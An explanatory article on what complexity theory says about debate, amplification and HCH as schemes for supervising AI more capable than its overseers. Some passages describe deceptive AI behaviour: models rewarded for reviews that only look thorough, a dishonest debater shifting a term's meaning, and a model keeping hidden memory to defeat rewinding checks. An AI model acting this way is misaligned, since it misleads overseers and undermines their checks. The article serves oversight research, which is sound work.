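# What complexity theory says about HCH, amplification and debate

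## Background: judges, proof systems and the schemes being compared

Debate, amplification and HCH are proposals for supervising an AI system that is more capable than the people who train it. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have compared such proposals using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The researchers model the human supervisor as a fast but limited algorithm, assume that the AI does its part as well as possible, and ask which problems the two can solve correctly.

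### The supervision problem

Developers train an AI model by rewarding good outputs, so somebody has to be able to tell which outputs are good. In easy cases, such as labeling photographs, people can do the task themselves and the model copies them. In harder cases people can't do the task but can recognize success. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot learning a backflip. Hardly anyone could steer the robot's joints through one, but anyone can see whether it worked. For other tasks, people can do neither. Someone who reads a model's security review of a large program may be unable to write such a review or to spot a vulnerability it missed. Training on that reader's approval rewards reviews that look thorough, whether or not they are, and a capable enough model may learn to produce them.

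### Debate, amplification and HCH

In debate, two AI models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner of this zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with someone choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of passports, since each debater had a reason to raise whatever would defeat the other's case. The exchange also stays short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out the other considerations. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

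In amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a human works with a model and there are no opponents. The human splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier ones and passes those to the current version of the model. For example, to work out whether a family can afford to move to another city, the human asks the model what rent and a nursery cost there and what the new salary comes to after tax, then does the sum. Developers train the model to give the human's final answer directly. In the next round, the model can answer whether the family can afford the move as a single subquestion, so the human can take on a bigger question, such as whether the family should move at all.

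HCH is what amplification would arrive at if training never introduced an error. Christiano's name for it is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person has, say, an hour to answer a question and can send subquestions to copies of themselves, who each have an hour and can do the same. If the question is whether a 400-page lease is fair to the tenant, the person at the top might ask ten copies about forty pages each. Each of those might ask ten more about four pages each, and each of those might ask ten more about a few clauses each. These three rounds of splitting involve 1,111 people (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000), none of whom reads the whole lease. HCH defines the answer that a model trained by amplification ought to approximate. Nobody intends to run it, but mathematicians can study it without training a model.

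Debate and HCH both deal with a tree of considerations too large for any one person to read. HCH visits the whole tree, with a human at every branching point. A debate follows one path from top to bottom and relies on the debaters to steer it to the flaw in a wrong answer.

### Decision problems and complexity classes

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about any input of a certain kind. For example, "is this whole number prime?" is a decision problem with infinitely many possible inputs, one of which is 91. Theorists focus on how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, and a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second.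 An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about 40 trillion years on the same machine. Polynomial time therefore serves as a rough stand-in for "feasible", although an algorithm that takes *n*⁵⁰ steps is also polynomial and is too slow to be useful.

A complexity class is a set of problems that have similar demands. Seven classes matter here.

| Class | Which problems belong to it | Example |
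|---|---|---|
| P | A program decides them in polynomial time | Is this whole number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Does this social network contain *k* people who are all friends with one another? |
| PSPACE | A program decides them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can Black force a win from this Go position, given a polynomial limit on the number of moves? |
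| EXP | A program decides them in exponential time (2 to the power of some polynomial in *n*) | Does this program stop within *t* steps? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, perhaps exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time | Can these tile designs cover an *N* by *N* floor with matching edges? |
| R | Some program decides them and always halts | Is this statement about adding whole numbers true? |
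| RE | Some program eventually confirms every "yes", but may run forever on a "no" | Does this polynomial equation have a whole-number solution? |

The Clique problem shows the gap between finding a solution and checking one. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair.

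In the EXP and NEXP examples, the task is so large because numbers are written in digits. A *t* close to 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a hundred digits to write, so a short input can specify an astronomically long run or an astronomically large floor. The RE example is Hilbert's tenth problem. A program can try every combination of whole numbers in turn, which will find a solution if one exists but will run forever if none does. No program can avoid this in general, because Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich showed that the problem is undecidable and therefore outside R, as Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*.

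The classes form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊊ R ⊊ RE

Here ⊆ means that the class on the left lies inside the class on the right, and ⊊ means that the two are also known to differ. Most of the inclusions are easy to see. P lies inside NP because a program that can solve a problem unaided can ignore the proof. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every short proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a memory of *m* bits has only 2ᵐ possible contents. A program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so one that halts must do so within exponentially many steps.

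Only some of the first few classes are known to differ from one another. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that more time allows a computer to solve more problems, and P ≠ EXP follows. To see why, let D be a program that reads the text of another program, runs that program on its own text for 2ⁿ steps, and then gives the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time, so the problem it decides is in EXP. Suppose a polynomial-time program M decided the same problem. When both programs are given M's text, padded with idle lines until 2ⁿ exceeds M's running time, D answers the opposite of M, so M does not decide the same problem.

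Since P differs from EXP, at least one of the three links between them (P to NP, NP to PSPACE, PSPACE to EXP) must be strict. Nobody has proved which. This affects how much a theorem about AI supervision is worth. Suppose a scheme lets a polynomial-time judge settle every problem in PSPACE. If P and PSPACE turned out to be equal, the judge could have solved all those problems alone, and the scheme would have added nothing in principle. The gain rests on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. That is a safer bet than P ≠ NP, because NP sits between the two: a proof of P ≠ NP would settle P ≠ PSPACE at once, while the reverse does not hold. A scheme that reaches EXP needs no conjecture, since EXP contains problems that no polynomial-time judge can solve. (Even then the comparison is with a judge working alone. Whether EXP goes beyond NP, where the judge has one proof to check, is also open. Only at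 NEXP is the advantage over NP a theorem.)

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity, and P versus PSPACE is also open. AI systems have settled several related questions. In October OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant *c* above zero. The new algorithm beats that bound but is still far slower than polynomial, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that it gives nothing new for NP problems such as Travelling Salesman. In November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. Fortnow concludes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson cut his confidence in P ≠ NP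 from 97% to 95% after the October result, and later put it at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

### Proof systems

The supervision problem resembles one that complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. A proof system has a judge with limited time, whom theorists call the "verifier", and one or more provers, who have unlimited computing power and may lie. The provers try to persuade the judge that the answer to a question is yes. An honest prover must be able to succeed when the answer is yes, and every prover must fail when it is no, except perhaps with a tiny probability.

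NP is the simplest case. One prover sends one message, such as the list of 300 names, and the judge checks it.

Allowing a conversation helps, provided the judge can toss coins. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls, and the prover claims they have different colours. No single message could settle the matter. The judge hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees two colours can always tell, but if the balls are identical the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Without the coin, the conversation would add nothing, because the prover could predict every question and send the whole exchange as one message, which is NP again. Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved in 1990 that a coin-tossing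 judge talking to one prover can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem.

A judge can verify still more with two provers who cannot communicate with each other. The judge can ask each prover questions whose answers ought to agree, as detectives do with suspects in separate rooms. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that this lets the judge verify the answer to any problem in NEXP.

Debate also has two provers, but they hear everything and are opponents. The judge no longer needs to flip coins, because each debater has every reason to ask the question the other would least like to answer. Shamir's single prover already reaches PSPACE, but debate uses a second AI because Shamir's method rewrites the judge's checking procedure as algebra. That can be done when the procedure is a computer program, but nobody knows how to do it when the procedure is a person forming an opinion.

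### The human as an algorithm

Irving and colleagues applied these ideas to AI by replacing the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. H takes in a question, along with anything the models have produced in reply, and returns a single bit, true or false. The models may have any amount of computing power. If H answers a question *q* unaided, the class is P, which Irving and colleagues pair with supervised learning, where a model copies answers that people can work out. If a model supplies some evidence *x* and H checks the pair (*q*, *x*), the class is NP, which they pair with reinforcement learning, where the model tries things and a human scores the results. If two debaters alternate for polynomially many turns before the same kind of judge, the class is PSPACE. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger classified a list of proposals, including amplification, in the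 same way, and his results ranged from PSPACE through EXP to R.

A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the judge can follow some polynomial-time procedure under which optimal play by the models leads to the right answer on every input. The procedure may differ between problems. To judge a debate about who wins a game of Go, H checks the rules and counts the score, but H would do something else for a question about prime numbers. In practice, the procedure corresponds to good instructions for the human judge, and a theorem of this kind shows only that such instructions exist. Optimal play means that the models have found the best possible strategy for the game or training objective they face, not just a very good one.

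Assuming unlimited models is unrealistic but useful, because it isolates the supervision. If a scheme cannot get beyond NP even with perfect models, more computing power will not help, and the designer has to change the scheme. A proof that a scheme reaches a high complexity class is weaker evidence, because training may never find the optimal strategies that the theorem assumes. Irving and colleagues call their own results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. The mathematics gives them hope that the human's limits need not cap what a supervised model can do, so that the remaining limits lie in the models and the training. That hope also depends on H being an algorithm that follows its instructions without error, never gets tired and never becomes biased toward one of the debaters.

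## The case for debate: two competing arguers and a weak judge reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues reached PSPACE by adding statements to the debate one at a time and working out which questions the judge H can settle at each length. With no statements, these questions form the class P, and with one statement they form NP. In the NP case, the answer to a question *q* is yes whenever one debater, Alice, can find evidence *x* that makes H accept. Logicians write this as ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there exists".

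The exchange becomes a debate when Bob may reply. Suppose Meta wants to know whether suspending 1,000 accounts could break up every group of 300 mutual friends on Facebook. Alice names 1,000 accounts. Her list doesn't settle the matter, because the judge would still have to search the rest of the network for a surviving group, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Bob wins if Alice's list fails, so he does the search. If he finds a group, he names its members, and the judge only has to look up whether they are all friends and whether any of them is on Alice's list. The answer is yes if Alice has a list to which Bob has no good reply:

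∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Here ∀ means "for all", and the class is called Σ₂P. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula and moves the class up one level of the "polynomial hierarchy". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the levels differ. If P equalled NP, every level with a fixed number of statements would equal P, though PSPACE could still be larger.

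### Theorem 1 and its limit

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook theorem. For any PSPACE problem, there is a polynomial-time H such that the answer to *q* is yes exactly when ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) is true. Alice chooses the values after each ∃ and Bob chooses the values after each ∀. Alice can win whatever Bob chooses if the formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice chooses if it is false.

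The idea behind the textbook theorem can also be turned into a debate. Take a program with *m* bits of memory, which must halt within 2ᵐ steps if it halts at all. Alice claims that it goes from certain starting memory contents to final contents that mean "yes". She then states the contents at the halfway point. If her claim is false, her claim about at least one half of the run must be false too, whatever midpoint she gives. Bob picks a half to dispute, and Alice gives the midpoint of that half. After *m* rounds of this, they disagree about a single step of the program, which the judge can check. For a program with 1,000 bits of memory, the run could last 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but the debate ends after 1,000 rounds.

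*Writeup* (2020), a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on six months of debate research at OpenAI, explains why debate can't go beyond PSPACE. A program can try every possible debate in turn and work backwards from the judge's verdicts to see who wins with best play. It reuses the same memory throughout, so it needs little more than the space to store one transcript, and no transcript is longer than the judge can read. A program with polynomial memory can therefore answer any question that debate can. Better instructions for the judge won't raise this limit, although different debate rules might.

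### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving method with a counting problem. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in two and says how many primes each half contains. Her two numbers must add up to her previous claim. Bob then picks a half whose count he says is wrong.

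| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests that one number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Wherever Alice puts the extra prime, a false total means that her count for at least one half is false, and Bob can choose that half. If she had said 6 at the start, she could have told the truth in every round, and Bob would have had no way to win.

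Doubling the range adds only one round. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate takes 333 rounds, and the judge does one addition per round and one primality test at the end. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps. Bob needs to know which half is false, and Theorem 1 assumes that he has unlimited computing power to find out.

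### Why add a second prover

A single prover already suffices for PSPACE if the judge can toss coins. This is Shamir's theorem, written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof". Debate's second prover is worth having because of how Shamir's proof works. The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The arithmetic agrees with the logic when *x* and *y* are 0 (false) or 1 (true), but the new formula is a polynomial, so it also has a value at other numbers. For example, "or" comes to −7 when *x* = 3 and *y* = 5.

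These extra values let the judge catch lies with little computation. The judge works in a finite field, doing arithmetic on remainders after division by some large prime *p*. The prover makes claims about polynomials that summarise the whole problem, and the judge tests each claim at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places. If *d* is 3 and *p* is about a billion, a false polynomial passes a random test with a probability of at most about three in a billion, even if the lie affects only one case among exponentially many.

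Shamir's method doesn't work if part of the problem is a human's opinion. A person can say whether a lease is fair if it allows pets (pets = 1) and if it doesn't (pets = 0). The method would also need that person's verdict for pets = 5, and the verdicts at all such numbers would have to be values of a single polynomial.

Complexity theorists treat such a component as an oracle, a black box that anyone in the protocol may query but nobody can inspect. A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Theorem 1 relativises, because the alternation between Alice and Bob stays the same when H may consult an oracle, but IP = PSPACE does not. The judge queries the oracle only about situations that arise in an actual debate. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute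 (UK AISI) holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This rule of thumb applies when the judge is a human or something equally opaque. If a program does all the checking, as it can for formal mathematics, single-prover methods remain available.

Requiring results to relativise changes what a protocol needs for each class:

| Class | Enough if the result need not relativise | Enough for a result that relativises |
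|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two provers who share quantum entanglement | Two competing provers who can pass pointers to data of any size |

The right-hand column has a price. In the middle column the provers may all be liars working together, and the judge still catches them. In the right-hand column the judge is safe only if each prover is trying to beat the other. (The RE row is of purely theoretical interest, since no computer stores data of unlimited size.)

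### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues adopted cross-examination because of a problem they found when people debated physics puzzles in front of judges who didn't know the physics. One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. This debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent attacked the claim about spilling. The honest debater had too few words to explain the shift in meaning, and defining every such phrase in advance would take more text than the judge could read.

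Their remedy was to let a debater question copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies don't know what has happened since, so they can't choose the more convenient meaning. If they all give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever claim that meaning makes false. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

In theory, this cross-examination rule extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. For example, Alice might claim that certain tile designs can cover an *N* by *N* floor with matching edges, where *N* has a hundred digits. Her tiling is too large to write out, so in an ordinary debate she could bluff by waiting to hear which square Bob asks about and inventing neighbours to match. With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice which tile lies on a square and another copy which tile lies next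 to it. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so Alice's answers amount to a tiling fixed in advance. If no valid tiling exists, hers has a mismatch somewhere, which Bob finds and the judge checks by comparing two tiles.

The step up to NEXP still assumes optimal play, and Barnes and colleagues question whether their own scheme allows it. A debater does best by being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, which can't talk to one another. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams, in which a team loses if its members make different moves, and they suspect the game has no equilibrium. If they are right, there may be no optimal strategy for training to approach.

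### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long transcript, and human judges have limited time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the total bits of the transcript and original input that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They call the minimum the problem's debate query complexity.

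The method applies to any computation expressed as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the pointer takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits in total. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), that is 23 bits.

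The same trick shortens any other debate. Alice and Bob debate as usual, and then Alice works through the judge's checking procedure gate by gate while Bob looks for a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a constant times log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length allowed for each input length. Letting the judge toss coins does not meaningfully reduce the number of bits the judge must read.

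The judge can't read much less than this, either. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can consult at most 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, *k* must therefore be at least log₂ *n*. For a million-bit input this minimum is about 20, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the same figure for the number of bits a judge must read to check any problem of that size. That seems too low as a general estimate, because their formula gives 43 bits if the judge's checking circuit has *n*² gates. Still, finding a problem in NP that provably needs even log₂ *n* + 6 bits would be a breakthrough. It would show that the problem requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates, while the best proven bound of this kind is about 5*n*.

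It is less clear whether 23 bits means 23 quick glances for a human judge. The method requires everyone to know the judge's procedure gate by gate, whereas relativising results don't need that kind of access. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when the judge is an opaque system, such as a large language model, or when some steps require human values.

### Doing without an honest opponent

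Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with equal abilities, an incentive to compete, and one model that tells the truth. Theorem 1 doesn't strictly require a truthful debater, since Bob can be indifferent to the truth as long as he wants to win and can find Alice's mistake. But if Bob lacks either the motive or the ability, the judge has no protection. Suppose Bob names the range 1–8 in the first round of the prime-counting debate. Alice's count of 4 is correct there, so she tells the truth from then on. The judge ends up testing a number she is right about, and wrongly accepts that there are 7 primes up to 16.

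Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a relativising proof system with a single untrusted prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such system can work efficiently for every computation. Suppose the question is whether the number of "yes" verdicts among a million human judgements is odd. Changing any one verdict changes the answer, so the judge would have to check them all.

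Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the computation to be robust. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. A majority vote that splits 65 to 35 is robust for any ε below 0.15. They argue that this condition is natural when the oracle's answers are human judgements, since those contain errors anyway and a conclusion that depends on a single judgement isn't worth much.

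The condition makes spot checks effective. In the simplest version of their scheme, the prover uses cryptography to commit to a list of every question to the oracle and every answer. It then proves that the computation, run with that list, gives the claimed output. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so the judge picks entries at random and asks the real oracle those questions. When ε is 0.1, the chance that 44 random checks all miss is below 1%. The number of queries the judge needs is proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is.

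This version is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also give one that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. It needs roughly *d*/ε queries, where *d* is the number of layers in which later questions depend on earlier answers. If the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, one query is enough and the computation needn't be robust. A database can be put in that form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person.

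The robustness requirement rules out many tasks. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so one bad passage can change the verdict. Asking more people about each passage doesn't help. With 1,000 passages and 11 readers for each, there are 11,000 answers, and changing 6 of them can reverse the majority on one passage and therefore the verdict. So ε must be less than 1/1,800, and the judge would need more checks than there are passages. In a debate, a competent opponent points to the bad passage and the judge reads that one.

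Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, keep the robustness condition but replace the cryptography with rewinding, which is possible with an AI model but not with a person. Developers save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The prover can't adapt its second answer to the first question because restoring the state erases its memory of that question. As in cross-examination, this in effect fixes all the answers in advance, but it needs only one model. After a one-time step to process the circuit, the judge makes on the order of 1/ε oracle queries, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues count avoiding cryptography as an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions that AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny, and they give recent AI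 work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis as one example.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a judge modelled on one from the 2018 debate paper, an image classifier that tries to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection. In the 2018 paper, the classifier was 59.4% accurate on random pixels and 88.9% accurate when two debaters chose the pixels. Guan and colleagues instead took many random six-pixel views of the same image and asked whether a majority of the classifier's guesses favoured a given digit. As the number of views grew from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), the judge's median number of queries stayed at about 76, because at every size about 31% of the answers would have had to change to alter the result. On the largest circuits, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct calculation.

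This test shows that the protocol runs and what resources it uses, but gives little evidence about whether anyone needs it. Guan and colleagues point out that the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. They had also selected 50 images on which the vote was robust. The protocol would be worth using for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose the next question, but the test included neither.

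Rewinding also protects the judge only if the prover keeps no memory between runs. A dishonest model that could store a record of earlier questions outside the saved state could use it to tailor its answers again. If the model can write files or send messages to other programs, the developer would have to restore those files and programs too.

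## The case for recursion: amplification and HCH reach PSPACE, EXP or every decidable problem

Amplification also uses a single model, but nobody cross-checks its claims. People work through the parts of a question themselves, with the model's help. Irving and colleagues thought of debate while trying to understand amplification better, and their 2018 paper compares the two.

### Games and recursion

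Two definitions of PSPACE match debate and amplification. The first uses two-player games of at most polynomially many moves, and a debate is such a game. The second uses recursion, where a procedure splits a problem into smaller ones of the same kind and applies itself to each. PSPACE is the set of problems such a procedure can solve if the splitting goes at most polynomially many levels deep, and amplification is a procedure of this kind. The tree of subquestions can still be enormous, with 10¹⁰⁰ people at the bottom level if everyone asks ten subquestions and there are 100 levels of splitting. But a program can work through the branches one at a time and keep only the current one in memory.

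Amplification and debate have similar parts. Amplification needs someone to write subquestions, a model to answer them and someone to combine the answers. The model corresponds to a debater, and the person who combines the answers corresponds to the judge. But in amplification the subquestions come from a human, or from a model that copies how humans write them, whereas in debate Bob chooses which point to raise and learns to choose by trying to beat Alice. The training signals differ too, because a debater learns from one verdict on the whole debate, while amplification corrects the model on each question separately. Irving and colleagues therefore call the equivalence "far from exact", though they think designers could move either scheme closer to the other.

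Bob's training gives debate an advantage when there are many options. Suppose someone is choosing among 1,024 holiday destinations and can compare only two at a time. With amplification, the person at the top asks for the best destination in each half of the list, then compares the two replies. Each question splits in half again, so the tree is ten levels deep and takes 1,023 comparisons. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge makes one comparison. For a million destinations, the tree would need twenty levels, but the debate would still need only two statements. The advantage disappears if developers train the writer of subquestions as an opponent, as they do with Bob. It also doesn't affect the complexity class, because two statements and log *n* levels are both within a polynomial limit.

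### Hubinger's definition

Hubinger published his list of proposals and complexity classes on 16 July 2020. Each proposal trains a model M to minimise a loss function, which measures how far M's outputs are from what the training calls for. Hubinger says that a proposal "accesses" a class if it reaches the class in the sense already defined, where optimal play means minimising the loss. The human H's polynomial-time strategy must lead every model that minimises the loss to the right answers.

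H may call M while following the strategy, and each call counts as one step, however much computation M uses to answer. The strategies below would not run in polynomial time without this convention. The definition doesn't require H to be able to check M's answers. H trusts them because H knows that M is optimal.

All of Hubinger's results are lower bounds. Describing a strategy proves that a proposal reaches at least a certain class, but someone may later find a better strategy, as happened with weak HCH after six days.

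In amplification, the loss compares M's answer to each question with the answer H gives when H can consult M. A model that minimises the loss therefore satisfies

M(*q*) = H(*q*, M) for every question *q*.

This is HCH written as an equation.

### Passing the whole tape along

Hubinger's proofs give the people in the tree instructions for simulating any program in the class. The program is a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a small number of internal states. Each cell holds one symbol. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine, according to fixed rules, what to write in that cell, which way to move the head and which state comes next. The machine halts when it enters the "accept" (yes) or "reject" (no) state.

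In Hubinger's first strategy for weak HCH, the person at the top writes out a Turing machine's starting tape and state and asks a copy what the machine will eventually output. The copy carries out one step. If the machine has halted, the copy reports the result. Otherwise, it writes out the new tape and state and asks another copy the same question. Each copy passes the final result back up the chain unchanged.

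The proof is by induction on the number of steps the machine has left. A person who sees the machine halt gives the right answer. If people answer correctly when *k* steps are left, they also do so when *k* + 1 are left, because the person carries out one step and passes on the next person's correct reply. Each message contains the whole tape, so the strategy works only for machines whose tape stays polynomially long, and PSPACE is the class of problems those machines can solve.

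This chain can be exponentially long, but a person could shorten it by asking one copy for the tape after half of the steps and another copy to run the second half from there. A run of 1,024 steps then takes ten levels instead of about a thousand. Debate uses the same halving method, but here people work through both halves because no opponent picks out the wrong one. This method reaches PSPACE with polynomial depth, in line with the 2018 comparison.

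### Asking about one cell at a time

A program that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, which nobody could read or write. On 22 July 2020 Hubinger published a strategy that never sends the tape. He had already used it for another proposal, market making, but hadn't been sure it would work here. Meanwhile, a reader had sketched much the same argument in a comment on the first list.

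In the new strategy, people ask each other two kinds of question:

- After step *t*, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under its head?
- After step *t*, what symbol is *j* cells to the right of the head? (A negative *j* means to the left.)

Suppose the machine always halts within 1,024 steps and then stays in its final state. The person at the top asks for its state after step 1,024 and passes on "accept" or "reject". The person who receives that question asks three subquestions about step 1,023: the state and the symbol under the head, the symbol one cell to the left, and the symbol one cell to the right. Suppose the replies are "state B, reading 0", "1" and "0", and that in state B, reading 0, the machine writes 1, moves left and enters state C. The answer is then "state C, reading 1".

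A question of the second kind might be which symbol is three cells to the right of the head after step 900. The person asks a copy for the state and symbol after step 899 and looks up which way the head moved. If it moved left, the cell was two cells to the right of the head's old position, so the person asks a copy which symbol was there after step 899. If a question is instead about the cell the head has just moved from, the person already knows what the machine wrote there. At step 0 the tape contains the original question, so the person can answer without asking a copy.

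The messages are short, since a step number between 0 and 1,024 takes 11 bits and an offset takes 11 bits and a sign. Each person asks at most three subquestions and looks up one rule. After step *t*, only cells within 1,024 − *t* of the head can matter, so there are at most about 1.05 million (1,025²) different questions. The tree of people is far bigger because different branches repeat the same questions. It grows at least as fast as 2ᵗ, so for 1,024 steps it has more than 10³⁰⁸ people.

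If a machine can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, each step number has at most 302 digits, which a person can still read. Even when the number of steps is exponential, the step numbers have only polynomial length, so weak HCH accesses EXP. This gain doesn't depend on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. Textbook proofs use the same idea. In *Lecture 35*, Minea (2019) describes a machine's run as a table with a row for each step and a column for each cell. The table is too large to store, but the address of any one entry is short.

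The strategy works because each copy sees only its own question and can't adapt its answer to what others have said. Ordinary debate lacks this protection. Barnes and colleagues describe a machine whose tape is too long to fit in the transcript. A dishonest debater can describe the tape at the halfway point so vaguely that the honest one can't tell which half of the run to challenge. Cross-examination restores the protection and takes debate past EXP to NEXP. The extra power comes from guessing, since a debater can commit to a floor tiling found by any means, while the people in an HCH tree have to calculate everything they report.

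### Depth and message length

The 2018 paper places amplification at PSPACE and Hubinger's second post places it at EXP because Irving and colleagues limit the recursion to polynomial depth, while Hubinger limits only the length of the messages. His EXP strategy uses one level for each step of the machine, so a run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needs a tree about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels deep.

Complexity theorists understood this distinction long before anyone proposed HCH. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines that can split into several copies at any step. Each copy runs separately and reports "accept" or "reject" to its parent. At some splits the parent accepts if any copy does, and at others only if all of them do. As in HCH, the copies communicate only with their parents and offspring. Chandra and colleagues proved two results about these alternating machines:

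- If every branch must end within polynomial time, the machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.
- If every copy has polynomial memory but there is no limit on time, they solve exactly the problems in EXP.

An alternating machine's time along a branch corresponds to depth in HCH, and its memory corresponds to message length. The proof that alternating machines reach EXP also resembles Hubinger's strategy. The machine keeps track of a step number and a position, guesses the nearby symbols at the previous step, and splits into copies to check the guesses.

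Hubinger did not prove an upper limit for weak HCH, but adapting the other half of the 1981 EXP proof gives one, though this is not a published theorem about HCH. Suppose that no message is longer than ℓ bits, where ℓ is polynomial in the length of the original question. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) possible questions, and a program can list them all in a table and go through it repeatedly. On each pass, it simulates the human on every unanswered question and fills in the answer if the table already contains every reply the human asks for. Each pass takes exponential time. The program stops after a pass that adds no answers, so it makes at most 2^(ℓ+1) passes, and the total time is still exponential. In the 1,024-step example, a table of about a million rows replaces more than 10³⁰⁸ people.

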